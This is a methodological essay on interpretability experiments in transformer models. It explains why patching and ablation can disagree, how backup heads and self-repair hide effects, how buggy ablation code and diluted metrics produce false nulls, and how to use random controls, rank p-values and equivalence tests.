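Patching and ablation can disagree about the same component even if nothing in the network reacts to the change. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, a single-author preprint, proves this for a simplified network in which each component adds a number to a score and the sign of the score decides the answer. Call a component's contribution *a* in the donor run and *r* in the recipient run. Then

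change from patching = a − r

change from ablating = −r

Neither quantity limits the other. Take two components that each contribute 1 in the donor run and −0.5 in the recipient run, and suppose nothing else affects the score:

| Recipient run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Original |
| Component 1 patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Flips |
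| Component 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Original |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undecided |

The two components are identical, so patching either one flips the answer, but ablating either one doesn't. A researcher who ablated component 2 as a control and counted flipped answers would record a null effect, even though component 2 provides half of the support for the original answer.

She could have detected the change of 0.5 by measuring the score itself, but this doesn't always reveal a component's contribution. If a component contributes 1 in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run, ablating it changes nothing, while patching it raises the score by 1. If it contributes 1 in both runs, patching changes nothing and ablating lowers the score by 1. Running both interventions at the control site is therefore a useful check.

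Khemais also reports a milder case from a small trained transformer. Patching the output of one MLP recovered a median of 104% of the difference between the two runs, but ablating the weights that feed this output still left the network answering 57% of inputs correctly. The two methods give different estimates of how much the MLP matters, but this is not a true null because the ablation did damage the network.

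Components that have no measurable effect when patched individually can also have a large effect together. When Ma and Rui patched individual heads at the newline in Gemma-3-27B, none had a measurable effect. Patching the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word together had no measurable effect either, but patching the top five together produced the donor's rhyme 46% of the time. A stricter version, which transferred only what these heads had read from the rhyme word, produced it 57% of the time, while patching random sets of heads never did. This is another reason for control sets to match the target set in size.

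Some evidence of this kind is weaker than it looks. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports 50 multi-head lesions, none containing a head that could produce the target impairment alone. But the search stopped as soon as the impairment's probability passed 0.5, so it added a second head only when no single head was enough. The paper notes that almost every head was needed largely because the lesions were built this way.

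### Self-repair

In real networks, an ablation can trigger self-repair, in which later components make up for the ablated one, so removing it has less effect than its normal contribution would suggest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which John gives Mary something and the model has to supply "Mary". Three heads normally write the correct name to the output. Ablating all three changed the margin between the correct and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

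A backup is a misleading control because ablating it alone may have no effect. Suppose a primary head adds 2 to the score, and its backup adds 2 only when the primary is missing. Ablating either one alone leaves the score at 2, and so does ablating an irrelevant head. The score falls to 0 only when both are ablated. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. More data from the intact model wouldn't distinguish the two.

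Their solution is to measure each candidate twice:

growth = effect of ablating the candidate with the primary heads removed − effect with them present

Ranking GPT-2 small's heads by growth placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time. The best score that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. As a control, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the primary heads in damage, depth and the size of the change in the output. When they removed these sets instead of the primary heads, the growth ranking's figure was only 40%, so the method depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

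To test whether a null effect at a control site hides a contribution, a researcher can ablate the control alone, the target alone, and both together. If the joint damage clearly exceeds the sum of the separate effects, the control does contribute, even though ablating it alone had no effect. The test can still miss a backup if a third component compensates for the loss of both.

Testing a site alone can badly underestimate its effect, as an experiment in *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) shows. They trained ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, with a token D giving the digit's position. Then they stopped the answer positions from attending to D in selected layers. Blocking layers 2 to 9 alone lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 91.0%, a loss of about 9 percentage points. When layers 0 and 1 were already blocked, blocking layers 2 to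 9 as well lowered it from 73.1% to 32.1%, a loss of 41 points.

Researchers disagree about what self-repair is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups don't switch on after an ablation, because the compensation is already there beforehand. They asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the answer. They then varied the signal in these core neurons. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is a neutral midpoint and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. At each dose, they measured how much another unit contributed to the answer, and fitted a line:

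contribution = own + γλ

A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core neurons when their signal is strong and opposes them less as the signal weakens. Of 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The units' contributions also changed roughly linearly with dose, whereas those of a backup that switched on at some threshold would not. A line fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

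Under this account, a control can also look inert because *own* and γ cancel. If *own* is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes nothing at the normal dose and 0.5 at the midpoint. Ablating it in the intact model would give a null effect even though it always responds to the core signal. Counterweights may be unusually common in this study, because Ahmad and colleagues considered only units whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

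A single explanation may not be enough. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads' response grew, while other heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Removing only the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup heads' response, so they seem to react partly to indirect effects. Both sides of the dispute agree that a component can have almost no effect in the intact model but matter a good deal after another component is damaged, and this matters more than the dispute for interpreting a null at a control.

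### Effects that cancel

An average can be zero even when an intervention changes the output on every prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word. The researchers replaced the model's state at one position with the state from a run without the instruction. When the model had obeyed the instruction, this patch raised the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.38, at layer 27. When the model had disobeyed, the patch lowered the probability by up to 0.15, at layer 24. If a patch raised the probability by 0.05 on three quarters of the prompts and lowered it by 0.15 on the rest, the average change would be zero.

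Part of the contrast in this study probably comes from its design. A patch near the end of the network almost reproduces the run without the instruction. The prompts where the model disobeyed were, by selection, ones where the forbidden word was likely with the instruction present, so patching in the run without it will tend to lower the word's probability. Whatever the cause, averaging over all the prompts can still hide the contrast.

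The researcher should therefore report the average absolute change alongside the average change, or plot the effect on each prompt. If she reads probabilities directly instead of sampling text, the model gives practically the same result every time. A change of 0.15 on a single prompt is then a real effect on that prompt, although it may not generalize to others.

### Huang's audit of head ablation

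A null effect can also come from a fault in the experiment. Juli Huang's audit of GPT-2 small, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found two such faults, one in the code that ablates a head and one in the measure of damage.

Each attention layer in GPT-2 small puts the results of its 12 heads side by side and multiplies them by an output projection, which mixes them. To remove one head, the code has to zero its result *before* the mixing. Huang found an existing implementation that zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output *after* the mixing. A toy layer shows why this fails. Suppose head 1 produces 3, head 2 produces 1, and the projection forms two output channels:

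| | First channel: head 1 + 2 × head 2 | Second channel: head 1 − head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 | 2 |
| Head 1 ablated correctly | 2 | −1 |
| First channel zeroed instead | 0 | 2 |

Zeroing the first channel removes part of head 2 and leaves head 1 in the second channel. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects from the faulty method correlated at only 0.057 with those from the correct one, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty code still changed the model's output, so the error was not obvious from the results. A null effect at a control head would have been meaningless, because the code had never ablated that head.

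Huang's remedy is to run automatic tests before the experiment. They check that the code zeroes the requested head's part of the projection's input and nothing else, and that switching off the intervention restores the original output.

The second fault was that accuracy could miss an ablation's effect. On simple addition, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the answers right, so no ablation could lower its score. On the main task, continuing a repeated sequence of four words, it got 99.5% right. Accuracy could fall there, but an ablation could also make the correct answer much less probable without changing the model's top choice. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

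The effects reported earlier (0.412 nats for the selected heads, 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers) come from the correct code and this measure. A drop of 0.412 nats (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474) multiplies the correct word's probability by e^(−0.412), or about 0.66. The average log-probability on this task was −0.83, a probability of about 0.44, so ablating the selected heads would typically lower it to about 0.29. The correct word could easily still be the model's first choice, and accuracy would then show a null effect.

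The selected heads passed both site controls, but it's much less clear that they matter for copying in particular. In the earlier suggestive result (p = 0.078), their effect was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on addition, compared with an average difference of 0.011 nats for random heads. In a larger rerun with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The selected heads still had a larger effect than both kinds of control heads (p = 0.001 each).

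Addition was a poor comparison task because the model can't do it. Log-probability can still change when accuracy is stuck at zero, but we can learn little from that about a skill the model lacks. A task the model performs well would have been more informative. Huang also used only zero ablation, so spoofing may account for some of the 0.412 nats. The audit is by one author and covers two closely related models, but the point about the output projection follows from the architecture, so it doesn't depend on sample size.

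### Other faulty metrics and missed sites

A metric can also dilute an effect until it looks null. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) patches single tokens in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. With one test case, only patching the token for that case's label recovered 100% of the original result. With 64 test cases and a metric averaged over all of them, patching any single token recovered little. The paper concludes that the computation can't be localized to one position under these conditions. Averaging may be a simpler explanation. If each test case has its own token and the patch affects only that case, even full recovery would move the average by just 1/64, or 1.6%. Measuring the effect on the patched case alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

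*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes an implementation of OLMo-3 in which an attention weight was left unfilled. The activations at the last position were identical for different prompts, so patching there from one prompt to another would have replaced an activation with a copy of itself and had no effect. A routine test that checks whether different prompts give different activations caught the fault.

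An intervention can also act in too many places. A model that generates text first processes the whole prompt, then adds one token at a time. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), the patching code runs at every step but changes activations only during the pass over the prompt. Otherwise it would also write the saved activations onto every generated token, and the researcher couldn't tell which site produced the result.

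### Positive controls

The best protection against an uninformative null is a positive control, a test that must show an effect if the method works. *Encoded Early, Used Late* includes one. Llama-3.3-70B takes part in conversations with partners of varying expertise. Just before the model's turn, the researchers replace its state at one layer with the state from a conversation with a different partner, the donor. A classifier applied to the last layer then estimates the partner's expertise, and they calculate normalized recovery from its estimates. When they patch the last layer itself, the classifier's input is the donor's state, so recovery must be about 1. It averaged 1.01, compared with 0.01 for patches at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

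The 1.01 shows that the patching code and the formula work, but not that a patch at layer 8 could have reached the last layer. As with the layer 1 control in *Represented but Ignored*, the model can still read the original input at earlier positions. So the null at layer 8 applies only to the patched position and doesn't mean that the early layers are unimportant for judging expertise.

The classifier is also a weak measure, because from about layer 40 classifiers could barely identify the partner's expertise. A recovery near 1 in the late layers may show only that the patch reproduced the donor's final state. But a check that doesn't use the classifier supports the null effect. With patches in the first layers, 97% of the model's five most likely next words stayed the same, compared with about 67% for patches at layer 32. These results come from one model and 28 synthetic conversations.

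*RouteVerify* (2026) replaces an activation with itself, which should leave the output unchanged. This check catches code that accidentally disturbs the model, but code that never intervenes would also pass. It therefore needs to be paired with a test in which the output has to change.

Running the positive control at the control site itself is more convincing. Darade and Thorat did the equivalent for one route through their digit-extraction models, from the token for D to the answer. They replaced what the answer positions read from that token with values from three kinds of donor prompt. When the donor differed only in N, or only in B, the models gave their original answer 100% of the time. When it differed only in D, they never gave the original answer and gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The route, the code and the recipient prompts were the same in all three conditions, so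 neither a blocked path nor a coding error can explain the two nulls. The nulls are unusually informative, especially because classifiers could decode quantities that depend on N and B from the same token. The main remaining difference between the conditions is how far each donor moved the activations, which researchers should also report.

Positive controls also have to come from the same layer as the null, because the test's sensitivity can vary between layers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether ablating a sparse autoencoder feature mainly harms predictions of the concept associated with it. This was true of 24% of the selected features in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, 58% in layer 16 of Pythia-410M, and none of the matched control features in either layer. The lower figure could mean that fewer features in layer 4 have specific effects, or that the test misses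 more of them. If the test detected only half of the real effects in that layer, for instance, the true share would be about 48%.

The strongest check on a null effect at a control site is to show that the same patch changes the answer to a different question. In the earlier prompts, "Today Anna said the Eiffel Tower is in" and "Today Peter said the Colosseum is in", the name is the control site. Suppose patching the activation at "Anna" over the one at "Peter" doesn't change which city the model gives. The researcher then continues the recipient prompt so that the model has to say who was speaking, and applies the patch again. Because of causal masking, the activation at the name depends only on "Today" and the name, so she can use exactly the same vector in both tests.

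If the answer changes from "Peter" to "Anna", the patch reached the intended site, changed the activation enough to matter and could affect a later answer. The null effect on the city is then much harder to dismiss as a failed intervention. It could still come from redundancy, or from heads that pass on the name but would not pass on a location. If she also patches the landmark and this changes the city but not the speaker, she has a double dissociation.

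## How many control sites are needed?

Suppose the researcher has run these checks and is confident that her control site really has no effect. If half of the sites in the model could change the answer, a control picked at random would still have had a 50% chance of having no effect.

More generally, let q be the share of sites with an effect. The chance that n randomly drawn controls all give nulls is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

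q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With one null control, the upper bound on the share of sites that have an effect is 95%, so the result is compatible with nearly every site in the model having an effect. Ten nulls lower the bound to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%.

The formula requires independent random draws from a pool that the researcher has defined, and the bound applies only to that pool, so draws from layer 12 give no bound for layer 20. If each control is a set of five heads, the bound applies to the share of such sets, which can be very different from the share of single heads. Drawing without replacement from a small pool makes the true bound somewhat lower, so the formula is conservative in that case.

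The bound also assumes that the test detects every real effect. If it detects only half of them, a random control shows an effect with probability q/2 and the bound doubles, so ten nulls rule out only values of q above 52%.

A hand-picked control doesn't meet these assumptions, because the researcher chose it for a reason that makes a null effect more likely. Patching "The" at the start of the prompt would have no effect even if every later position mattered. Hand-picked nulls therefore can't bound the share of sites with an effect, however many she collects.

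### Ranking the target among random controls

The target can be special even if the controls have some effect, as long as its own effect is unusually large. To test this, the researcher draws R controls at random and counts how many have an effect at least as large as the target's. If that number is b, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

If the target were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the R + 1 places in the ranking. The formula gives its chance of ranking this high or higher. Even if the target beats every control, p can't be lower than 1/(R + 1):

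| Random controls | Upper bound on the share with an effect, if all are null | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.091 |
| 19 | 15% | 0.050 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.048 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.017 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.0010 |

Huang's audit of GPT-2 small used 1,000 draws, for example, so its p-values of 0.001 are as low as they could be.

The middle column is also useful when the controls aren't null. If none of 20 controls matches the target, up to 14% of the pool could still match it. A target at only the 95th percentile of the pool would beat all 20 controls 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

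Without the added 1, p would be 0 whenever the target beats every control. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages leave out the 1 in permutation tests, which use the same formula. It also reports that published p-values are typically too low by about one divided by the number of draws, which would be about 0.05 with 20 controls. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1 is exact under certain conditions, including that the draws all differ from one another and from the original.

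For control sites, the important condition is that the target and the controls would be interchangeable if the target weren't special. Layer-matched draws violate this slightly because they leave out the target's heads. Suppose 12 of a layer's 32 heads are targets. Any two control sets of 12 then share about seven heads on average, but neither shares any with the target set, so the controls resemble one another too closely. If the effects of single heads simply add up, then for k targets among n heads, this inflates the target's typical distance from the control average, measured in control standard deviations, by a factor of

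√(n / (n − 2k)) = √(32 / 8) = 2

With two targets in the layer, the factor is only 1.07. The researcher can avoid the problem by drawing controls from all the heads in the layer for the rank test and excluding the targets only when she estimates the controls' average effect.

### Twelve ways of finding visual heads

The visual-head preprint by Kadir and Sonntag shows how misleading a single random control can be. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 1,152 heads that takes in images as well as text. To find heads that look at the relevant part of an image, they showed the model six pictures side by side, asked about one of them, and measured how much attention each head sent to it. They then selected the top 100 heads. They varied three parts of this procedure:

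- **The question.** It identified the picture by position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by content ("Find the truck.").
- **The tokens whose attention they measured.** These were the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question or the tokens of the generated answer.
- **The pictures.** They were comic panels or photographs.

This gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 sets of heads. For each one, the researchers drew 20 random sets with the same number of heads in every layer, and ran two tests on all of them.

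The steering test used a grid of four photos, one for each answer option. The researchers forced the heads to attend to the photo with the correct answer, then to a photo with a wrong one. The steering score is the difference in the probability of the correct answer between the two cases. In the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image. The masking score is how far the probability of the correct answer fell, minus the fall for an unrelated image that didn't show the answer.

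| | Steering score | Masking score |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 selected sets | −0.30 to +0.17 | −0.01 to +0.13 |
| Layer-matched random sets | −0.34 to +0.84 | Average close to 0 |
| Selected sets that beat all their controls | 0 | 7 |

The selected set with the best steering score reached 0.173, while its controls averaged −0.086. But two of the 20 controls scored at least as high as the selected set, so p = 3/21 = 0.14, the lowest of the 12 p-values. A single control drawn at random from those 20 would have had a 90% chance of scoring below the selected set. Another selected set scored 0.148, while its controls averaged 0.147.

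Better matching probably wouldn't have solved this. The 20 random sets for a given target all had the same number of heads in each layer, yet their scores differed by as much as 1.1. Differences in how strongly their heads attended to images explained only 3% of the variation in scores.

The masking test gave a much clearer result. The two best sets scored 0.116 and 0.126. Kadir and Sonntag compared each with 250 random sets, whose scores averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.007, so the best sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. A single control would probably have given the right impression here, because nearly all random sets scored close to zero, but the researchers could only know that after drawing many of them.

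These figures also make the effect sound larger than it is. Masking either set lowered the model's average probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88. The number of standard deviations is high mostly because the controls vary so little. The rank test ignores effect size. In a second masking test, two other sets beat all 100 of their controls (p = 0.01) with scores of only 0.004 and 0.001, where the maximum was 0.716.

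The researchers tested 12 sets at once, so they needed a stricter threshold of 0.05/12, or about 0.004. A p-value that small requires at least 239 control draws, so they drew 250 for the two best sets. They conclude that only these two sets are individually above their controls after this correction. But five other sets also beat all 20 of their controls in the masking test, and 20 draws were too few for them to pass, however large their effects. The strongest of the five scored 0.043. If its controls vary as little as those of the two best sets, it is about six standard deviations above them and would probably have passed with 250 draws.

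The steering result may also apply only to very strong steering. In a pilot with much weaker steering, the two sets that did best on masking had steering scores of 0.87 and 0.79, and each beat all five of its controls. With only five controls, p can't be lower than 1/6 (about 0.17), so the pilot isn't strong enough to count as a finding, but it is a good reason to run more controls.

### Two earlier papers with one random control

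Kadir and Sonntag took their questions and token choices from two earlier papers. They point out that each of those papers compared its heads with a single random set, which matters more for one paper than the other.

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, steered Qwen3-VL-8B with 100 heads that follow whichever comic panel the model is describing. When they pointed these heads at a panel, the model's answer described that panel 83.1% of the time. With one set of 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35, the figure was 14.6%. Each figure comes from 3,000 combinations of comic strip and panel, so the 14.6% is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points for those particular heads. We can't infer from it how another random set would have done, and with only one control set the smallest possible rank p-value is 0.5.

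The paper also reports results for two other control pools. Heads from the bottom 5% by gaze score, the measure used to select the targets, gave 14.7%, and heads from the bottom half gave 38.6%. With one result per pool, we can't tell whether the higher figure reflects the pool or the particular heads drawn from it. The target is far ahead of all three controls, but even if we treated them as three draws from the same pool, p would be 0.25.

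There is independent evidence that the gaze heads are a real group. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* identified 32 heads that read from the image in a different task, and 23 of them are among the 100 gaze heads, compared with about 2.8 expected by chance. This overlap supports the claim about what the gaze heads do, but not the claim that they steer the model better than other heads. Kadir and Sonntag's steering test does not refute the 83.1% either, because they measured the probabilities of four answer letters, not descriptions in the model's own words. We still do not know how often a random set of heads would do nearly as well on the original task.

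The other paper, *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), uses ablation to study models that draw a box around an object described in words. Ablating 20 selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 7.5%, while ablating 20 random heads left it at 86.1%. Using only one random set is less of a problem here, because random sets also had little effect in Kadir and Sonntag's masking tests.

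Park and colleagues also found the same contrast in all 11 models they tested. Suppose they drew a new random set of heads for each model. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, they would have the larger effect in all 11 models with probability (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.0005. Some of the models share a language model, so the results are less independent, but counting only the eight different language models still gives 0.004. One control per model can therefore support the claim that the selection *method* finds important heads, but it can't show how unusual the heads are in any one model.

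However, it doesn't rule out depth as an explanation, because the selected heads in the four main models are all in layers 14 to 25, while the random heads apparently came from the whole network. The layer-matched controls in the later study make this explanation less likely, although they come from a different task.

Kadir and Sonntag use a single random set in some of their experiments. On 11 steering tasks, 20 heads selected by the *Gaze Heads* method scored 0.139 and one random set scored 0.102, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ across 880 questions. This is convincing evidence that these two sets differ on questions of this kind, but by Kadir and Sonntag's own argument, it doesn't show that the selected set would beat other random sets.

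### When random controls don't score zero

Random controls also show what value to expect from an ordinary site, which may be far from zero. *Evidence-Type Competition*, a single-author preprint by Xun (2026), gives an example. Xun trained a small transformer on artificial worlds where two variables, X and Y, are negatively correlated even though raising X causes Y to rise. The prompt lists passive observations and experiments on X, and the model must predict Y for a given setting of X. The observations often lead it to predict that Y will fall as X rises.

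Replacing the observations with zeros usually corrects this. To find out where in the network the observations have their effect, Xun patched activations from runs with zeros into runs with the real observations, and measured how steeply the model's prediction of Y rose with X:

release ratio = (patched slope − original slope) / (slope with zeros − original slope)

A ratio of 0 means that the patch did not change the slope, and 1 means that it corrected the slope as much as removing the observations did. Patching all the observation positions at layer 2 or 3 gave a ratio of about 1. In the earliest layers this is close to guaranteed, since the two prompts differ only in the observations. Xun then looked for a few heads that might account for the effect, and patching the best eight gave a ratio of 0.20.

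Three *random* heads at layer 3 gave a ratio of about 0.4 in absolute value, so the ratio for the eight heads doesn't show that they account for a fifth of the effect. A permutation test comparing the eight heads with random ones gave p = 0.19, and Xun concludes that the search didn't isolate a small circuit.

The figure of 0.4 is an average of absolute values, which can't be negative, so it would be above zero even if the ratios themselves averaged zero. It doesn't mean that random heads typically correct the model. For example, ratios normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have an average absolute value of 0.4. When the sign was kept, the eight heads were only 0.25 above their random comparison, which puts that comparison near −0.05. Researchers should therefore calculate the target and control values in the same way, either both with the sign or both without.

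Ratios like this are also noisy when the denominator is small. Xun excluded worlds where the two slopes differed by 0.05 or less. In a world just above that limit, a change of 0.02 in the slope would give a ratio of about 0.4.

Scoring rules can also change the reference value. *Gaze Heads* uses six panels, so random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. But Gandikota and Bau count an answer as a miss if it is incoherent or almost identical to the unsteered answer, so a control can score well below chance. At the weakest steering strength, the random heads scored 4.5%. The right comparison for the target is the random heads' score under the same rules, not the chance rate.

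### Making the most of a small budget

The compute needed for a control depends largely on how the study measures effects. Kadir and Sonntag read the answer probabilities from a single pass through the model. Their masking test has 400 questions with two images each, so 250 control sets take 200,000 passes. Gandikota and Bau generate a written answer for each of their 3,000 combinations and use another model to judge it. Twenty control sets would require 60,000 answers, most of which would also need judging.

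If controls differ a lot from one another, using more controls and fewer prompts is better. In the steering test, the scores of the 20 random sets matched to the best selected set had a standard deviation of about 0.19. The sampling error for the selected set was about 0.02 with 400 questions. With 100 questions it would be about 0.04, still small compared with 0.19. The researchers could therefore have tested 80 random sets on 100 questions each with the same compute, lowering the smallest possible p from 0.048 to 0.012.

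A researcher can also start with 20 controls and stop if several of them match the target's effect. If eight of the 20 do, testing another 230 is very unlikely to change the conclusion. Stopping early doesn't raise the risk of a false positive if the researcher does it only to abandon the claim that the target is special.

A researcher who has already ablated every head separately can get controls without running the model again. She can rank a single target head against all the others in its layer. If the study averages the effects of separate ablations, as Huang's does, she can also build thousands of random sets from the same 144 stored effects. If she used those ablations to pick her targets, she needs to repeat them on new prompts.

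However, a stored scan can't provide more controls than there are heads. In a layer with 12 heads, a single target has 11 possible controls, so p can't be lower than 1/12 (0.083), even if you draw the same heads 1,000 times.

Adding up the stored effects of a set's members is also a risky way to estimate the effect of ablating the whole set. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Park and colleagues found that ablating the top five heads lowered accuracy by about 7 points, from 86.2% to 79.3%, and ablating the next five as well lowered it by about another 70, to 9.7%. The second drop was probably larger because the next five included backups for the first five, though one of the added heads may be crucial on its own.

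Kadir and Sonntag provide more direct evidence. In three comparisons, masking 71 to 91 heads together produced scores 0.029 to 0.036 above those of random sets. Random subsets of 9 to 29 of the same heads had average scores between −0.004 and 0. Adding up the subsets' scores would therefore suggest that the whole group has no effect.

This error is unlikely to be the same for targets and controls. Heads selected for the same function are more likely to back one another up than random heads are, so a sum will tend to underestimate the target set's effect more than a control set's. A sum can also overestimate the effect if the measure has a limit. If two heads each lower accuracy from 80% to 20% when ablated alone, their effects add up to 120 points, but accuracy can't fall by more than 80. Before relying on sums, the researcher should ablate the target set and a few control sets jointly and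 check that the sums predict the results.

If a researcher's claim is about the whole target set and she has compute for 20 runs, she should use them on 20 layer-matched sets, because each set covers all the relevant layers. If she is testing single heads, she must decide how to divide the runs between layers. The earlier example from Li and colleagues has two targets in layer 10, one in layer 15 and one in layer 19. Dividing the 20 controls in proportion to the targets puts ten in layer 10 and five in each of the other two layers.

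A small pilot might show that the spread of effects is three times as large in layer 10 as in the other two layers. To estimate the average control effect as precisely as possible, she should then divide the runs in proportion to each layer's number of targets times its spread, or 6:1:1. That would put 15 controls in layer 10, but only 14 heads there are eligible, so she tests all 14 and three in each of the other layers. She then weights the three layer averages by the number of targets in each layer.

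She shouldn't pool these 20 effects into one ranking, because layer 10 would supply 70% of the controls but only half of the targets. Ranking each target within its own layer avoids this imbalance, but with only three controls in layer 15, the target there can't get a p-value below 0.25. To test that head separately, she needs to ablate all 15 other heads in its layer, and even then the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625.

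## Which statistics support a claim of site specificity?

A claim of site specificity is about the difference between the effects at the target and the control, so it needs a test of that difference. Researchers often test the two effects separately instead, and report that the effect at the target is statistically significant and the effect at the control isn't. Neither of those tests measures the difference.

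Suppose patching the target raises the logit difference by 0.40 on average and patching the control raises it by 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.15. The target's effect is 2.7 standard errors from zero (p = 0.008) and the control's is 1.0 (p = 0.32). If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is

√(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21

The difference is 0.25, or about 1.2 standard errors, so p is about 0.24. The two sites could easily have the same effect.

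Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, noted that this mistake was common in applied research and wasn't limited to p-values on either side of an arbitrary threshold, such as 0.049 and 0.051. A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which correspond to effects of 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between the effects is only 1.53/√2 ≈ 1.1 times its standard error, or p ≈ 0.28.

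Neuroscientists make this mistake about half the time. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals and found 157 that compared two effects, 78 by testing the difference and 79 by relying on two separate tests. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, the error was just as common in neuroscience a decade later, at least in comparisons between the sexes.

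A well-known oxytocin study closely resembles a control-site experiment. Researchers gave people oxytocin and had them play a trust game and a control game that involved only risk. Oxytocin had a significant effect in the trust game (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but not in the control game (p = 0.98), and the researchers concluded that it specifically affects trust. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* calls this conclusion invalid because they never tested the difference between the two effects.

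Testing each site separately is especially misleading when researchers run the control on fewer prompts to save compute. Suppose both sites have an estimated effect of 0.30, but the control was run on a quarter as many prompts. If the target's standard error is 0.10, the control's will be about 0.20. The target's effect is then significant (p = 0.003) and the control's isn't (p = 0.13), although the estimates are identical.

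### Compare the sites prompt by prompt

It's better to run both interventions on the same prompts and analyse the difference for each prompt:

dᵢ = effect at the target on prompt i − effect at the control on prompt i

The direct contrast is the average of these differences. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of independent prompts. This automatically takes account of the correlation between the two effects:

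SE(difference)² = SE(target)² + SE(control)² − 2ρ × SE(target) × SE(control)

Here ρ is the correlation across prompts. It will often be positive, since a prompt on which the model barely prefers its answer may react strongly to a patch anywhere. In the example above, it makes a large difference:

| Correlation across prompts | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
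| 0 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the same two averages are good evidence that the target has a larger effect. A reader can't work this out from the separate standard errors, so a study should report the contrast and its interval.

With several controls, the researcher can subtract their average effect on each prompt from the target's effect. This tests whether the target has a larger effect than the average of those particular controls. The rank test described earlier addresses whether the target's effect is also unusually large compared with other sites.

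### When is a control effect negligible?

The contrast can be significant even when the control also has an effect. With enough prompts, a target effect of 0.40 would differ significantly from a control effect of 0.35. A non-significant control effect may only mean that the test was too weak to detect one. Researchers in other fields often overlook this. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that titles described non-significant results as "No Effect" in 84% of cases.

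An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher assumes that the control has a meaningful effect until the data show otherwise:

1. Before measuring the control, choose the largest effect that would be negligible. This is the margin.
2. Estimate the control's effect and its 90% confidence interval.
3. Conclude that the effect is negligible only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

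The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the effect is below the upper margin, and the other tests whether it is above the lower margin.

Suppose the margin is 0.10 and the control's effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The interval is 0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.05, or −0.03 to 0.13, so the control fails. It isn't significantly different from zero either. The researcher simply doesn't have enough data, and if the estimate stayed at 0.05, she would need about 2.7 times as many prompts to pass. Other combinations are possible:

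| Control effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Negligible, with a margin of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No | Not shown |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.40 | No | Not shown |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.06 | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the control has a real effect, but one that the researcher had already decided was too small to matter.

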